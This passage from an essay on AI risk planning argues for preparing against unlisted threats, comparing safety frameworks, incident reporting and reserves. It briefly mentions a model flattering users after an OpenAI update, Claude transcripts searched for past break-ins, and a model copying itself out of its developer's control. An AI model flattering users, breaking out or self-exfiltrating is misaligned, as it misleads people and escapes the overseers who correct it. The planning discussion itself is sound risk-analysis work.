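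A computer model can only combine the uncertainties that somebody put into it. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as which kind of AI succeeds and who leads its development. The possible values of these features combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, but a threat that depends on a fifteenth feature is in none of them. The researchers then used expert forecasts to narrow the scenarios to four, which would also leave out anything the experts had overlooked. The eight variations in "The Year 2000" had the same weakness on a smaller scale. The table above addresses it only crudely, by treating unlisted threats as a quantity without saying what they are.

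### Threat models that fail separately

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. The designers had meant the systems to be independent, but the control cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues use the fire as an example of a "common-mode failure."

Threat models that share an assumption can all fail together. Suppose an organisation has five models, each depending on an assumption with a 20% chance of being false. The chance that all five models rest on false assumptions is about one in 3,000 if the assumptions are independent, but one in five if the models share the same one. A planner who only counts the models would miss this difference.

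Planners can test a set of threat models by writing down the main assumption behind each one, supposing that it is false, and seeing how much of their work would still be useful. Many threat models assume that dangerous AI will come from a handful of large companies, so that governments can control it by regulating those companies. A set built entirely on that assumption needs at least one model in which people run capable AI on their own computers, beyond the developers' control. It would also benefit from a model in which harm builds up slowly and no single incident draws attention. Each added model takes effort away from the others, so it makes sense to add models with different assumptions and drop those that differ only in the details.

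Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more systematic search for hazards. They criticise current practice for assessing only the hazards that people commonly cite. In their method, assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it can access, and work forward to the harms that could follow. The approach comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers know the parts of a machine and how often each one fails. The researchers acknowledge that modern AI is harder to divide into parts and may fail in ways that no diagram shows. For threats that nobody can foresee, they recommend adaptable strategies and an ample buffer in the risk estimate.

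### Measures that work against many threats

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes measures that apply to a whole type of risk from measures that interrupt one route to harm. Checking customers' identities and protecting a model from theft make any deliberate misuse harder, whether the user wants to build a weapon or run a fraud. To find the narrower measures, Chin traces each step from a model's abilities to the harm and looks for places to intervene.

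A company can go back to an earlier AI model whatever is wrong with the new one, so keeping that option helps with problems nobody listed. OpenAI's trouble with flattery is a small example. None of the tests the company used to decide on the release had measured flattery, but it could withdraw the faulty update within days. Withdrawal is harder once people depend on a product. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether a few months later, users who had grown attached to it objected.

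Planners can estimate how well their measures would work against unlisted threats by removing one threat from the list, choosing measures for the rest, and estimating how much those measures would have reduced the one they removed. Repeating this for every threat gives an average that can stand in for the unknown figure in the worked example. The average will tend to be too optimistic, because the threats on a list usually resemble each other more than they resemble something nobody has imagined. There is therefore little reason to fund a general measure that fails even this test.

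Planning for a good outcome is another way to rely less on a list of bad ones. Convergence Analysis argues that designing a strategy to reach one outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid many. It calls accounts of how catastrophe is averted "theories of victory" and says researchers have published far less about them than about threat models. Such a plan can still fail because of something its planners overlooked. It also has to keep reducing risk, since a steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century.

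### Incidents, warning signs and reserves

Incident reports can reveal a threat that no forecaster listed, provided the reporting rules cover harm in general rather than particular causes. By the 1980s, for example, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2003 SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries. Governments responded by rewriting the rules in 2005, and countries must now report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause, within 24 hours of assessing it.

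Mengesha cites these regulations as a model for AI because they set a deadline for passing on a warning. But a warning doesn't guarantee a response. After the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Covid on 30 January 2020, many governments did little for weeks.

Records also help, because investigators can search them later for things nobody was looking for at the time. Anthropic could search for past break-ins by Claude only because it had kept the transcripts. But incident reports are little use against a threat whose first occurrence is a catastrophe, and they can narrow people's attention to what has already happened. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses flood plain residents thought worth worrying about.

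Dated warning signs address a different problem, assumption drag, which kept demographers expecting high birth rates for years. A planner who relies on an assumption writes down in advance what would count against it, and by when. For example, a planner who believes that only the largest companies can build dangerous models might write that no freely downloadable model will be able to run a cyberattack without human help before 2028. If one does, the planner has to reopen the list then and can't explain the event away.

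Mengesha points out that such signs are expensive to maintain. False alarms reduce their credibility, missed alarms let harm grow, and without steady funding the monitoring becomes an occasional review, too infrequent to give warning. A company that writes down its triggers also gives up some freedom in how it reacts, which is one reason companies resist doing so.

Reserve capacity means money, computing power and skilled people not assigned to any listed threat. *Memo on the grain of truth problem* suggests accepting that surprises will come and investing in the ability to act fast. It warns that this is costly and that research communities may have forgotten how to act in the real world. Mervin Kelly's physicists at Bell Laboratories were a reserve of this kind. They had broad skills and useful work to do in the meantime, whereas a team that waits idly for a surprise is much easier to cut.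 A reserve also helps only if there is enough warning to use it, since staff who need six months to build a defence can't help with a crisis that lasts a week.

Outside critics cost less, and a few might have persuaded the Commission on the Year 2000 to put women on its agenda. They are most useful if they write their own lists before seeing the organisation's, because the car experiment suggests that people who see a list first tend to accept its categories. They also need a way to change the portfolio, since Fred Iklé's doubts about the Commission's choice of problems changed little.

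### Which frameworks have room for unlisted risks

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Chin notes that the code lists cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess all of these and also agree to look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. An unlisted risk can therefore come to light through the company's own search or through an incident. The search is the weaker of the two because the company makes the first judgement about whether a new risk is serious enough to assess, and each one it finds means more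 work.

Company frameworks mostly cover a few dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats advanced cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as the areas of agreement. Chin examined sudden loss of control and the two kinds of misuse on the Forum's list because companies already test for them. Chin also examined gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which those standard tests don't cover.

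In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These conditions help the company concentrate on dangers it can test for. They also make it hard for a slow or vague threat to qualify, and a threat that nobody has described yet is bound to be vague. But the framework also lists areas that need more research before the company can set thresholds for them.

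Mengesha credits the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but he criticizes each framework for treating its hazards separately. None has an explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable. He also lists psychological harm to vulnerable users among the gaps.

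One proposal is a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. The registry could contain only scenarios that somebody had thought of, but officials who have already worked out whom to call and who can order a shutdown can reuse much of that work in a different emergency.

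In 2024, Peter Slattery and his colleagues published the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 777 risks taken from 43 earlier classifications. They sorted the risks into 23 subdomains and found that the average classification covered only 34% of these subdomains, which is evidence that a typical list of AI risks leaves out most of the subjects experts have raised. Some classifications were narrow on purpose, so the figure exaggerates how much the experts overlooked. In 2025 the team added another subdomain, for risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other.

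A company can quickly find published risks missing from its own framework by comparing it with the repository, but this won't reveal risks that nobody has published. Of the three, the EU code has the clearest route for dealing with unlisted risks, because it calls for companies to report harm whatever the cause.

### The case for specific measures

There are good reasons to doubt that general measures deserve most of the money. The 30% figure for measure B was an assumption, and many general measures may achieve much less. A company can write an emergency plan without becoming any safer. Specific measures are usually easier to check, because a tester can try to get instructions for a known weapon out of a model and count how often the attempts fail, but nobody can run that test for a threat that hasn't been described.

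Protective measures can also change behaviour for the worse. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. A general safeguard for AI could have a similar effect if developers released riskier models because they trusted it to catch any problem.

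An allowance for unlisted threats is also easy to abuse. Anyone can defend a favourite project by saying that it might help against something unknown, and no evidence can refute the claim. Imagining exotic dangers in detail can also make them seem real. In the 1970s, biologists who worked on splicing genes warned the public about remote risks from new organisms, and people soon forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, according to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote. Preparing for unlisted threats also does nothing about known dangers that people neglect. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's chance of failure. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 after its engineers had become certain that they had solved its problems.

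Mengesha wants much more preparation for failure, but he grants that prevention still matters most for existential risks. His argument is about where additional effort does the most good, and he thinks even 99% reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure.

The best argument for preparing for specific threats is probably that some defences take years to build, so a reserve fund can't provide them in time if work starts only once the threat has arrived. For example, if someone uses AI to design a virus and then releases it, withdrawing the model or writing a good incident report will not stop the disease. People will need vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air, and someone has to start work on all of these long before the outbreak. Even if it were built for an engineered pandemic, the same equipment would also protect people from a natural pandemic or a laboratory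 accident.
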